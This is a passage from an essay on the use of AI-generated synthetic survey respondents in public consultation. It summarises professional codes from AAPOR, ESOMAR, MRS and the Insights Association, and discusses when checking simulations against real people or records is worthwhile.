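Research associations have started to regulate synthetic respondents, mostly by requiring researchers to be honest about using them. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, defines research participants as human beings. Silicon samples and digital twins don't count, and researchers shouldn't call data from them a "poll" or a "survey". Anyone who includes generated answers in a study of public opinion has to identify them, explain how they were produced and report the number of human responses. The town report that counted twelve simulated people as disabled participants would break these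 rules.

In AAPOR's *Task Force on Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research Report*, Rothschild and colleagues consider synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research. They think these responses can be useful for testing questionnaires before real people answer, but say that a study that replaces respondents should ideally still include some real people. These are the task force members' views, not necessarily AAPOR's. They say a new subcommittee will continue to expand the guidance.

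The international code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a global association for market researchers, has a wider reach. ICC/ESOMAR (2025) reserves the word "individual" for human beings and defines a synthetic persona as a digital representation that mimics real people or groups. Under the code, researchers remain responsible for their work whatever technology they use, including on self-service platforms. ICC's *Marketing and advertising* lists clients among those the code covers, so a design team that buys simulated interviews can't leave all the responsibility to the vendor. However, the code is self-regulatory, and a town council may never have agreed to it.

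The Market Research Society (MRS), a British professional body, has published more mixed advice. Its *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (March 2025) noted that ordinary research can misunderstand or overlook small but important groups, and suggested that synthetic data might help researchers explore unusual cases. MRS's May 2025 paper of the same title called it a false assumption that more synthetic data leads to better decisions. It warned that heavy use can reinforce outdated or incorrect conclusions, and recommended synthetic data as a "precision tool". *MRS Delphi Group releases synthetic data report*, on MRS's news site Research Live, includes a warning that synthetic data can flatten diverse groups.

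These position papers identify the right danger, but a designer still has to work out how to measure it for a particular group.

### When checking needs the people the team hoped to skip

To check a model's account of a group, the team has to recruit the people it hoped to avoid recruiting, as it would to build a digital twin. Rothschild and colleagues think synthetic responses will probably be less accurate for populations that are more expensive to reach. If so, the town would spend the most on checking the simulations that were most likely to fail.

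*This human study did not involve human subjects* asks whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to measure a model's errors would do just as well with those answers alone. For a single question, they usually would. A 14% gain makes 30 interviews as informative as 34, and few teams would build and test a simulation to save four interviews. The 30 claimants can also explain their answers and raise problems that nobody asked about. In a national health survey, a 13% gain on 10,000 responses might justify the work.

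Checking makes more sense when a team has many questions for the same people. With the random selection described above, claimants would answer 10 questions instead of 40. This helps a small group whose members are tired of being consulted, provided the team can accept the model's average error on the other 30.

Designers don't need a reference sample when they use a model to suggest objections or test draft questions, because they can check each suggestion in another way.

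If the team can't reach the group, it may still have records to compare with the model's account. The town could check which problems from its complaints, appeals and helpline calls appear in that account. People who complain are not typical, but a problem that appears in the records and not in the model's account is a definite omission.

Using such records to build simulated claimants raises a question of consent. *Code in Action*, from the Insights Association, an American trade body, points out that research participants may not expect their answers to help create simulated respondents, and says consent forms should account for this. The same concern applies to someone who only called a helpline about a late payment.

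If the team has no members of the group to ask and no records to consult, it can't check its guess and should choose a decision it can reverse. The town could offer both a paper form and confirmation by text message for the first six months, count who uses each, and wait for those figures before signing any contract for phone confirmation.
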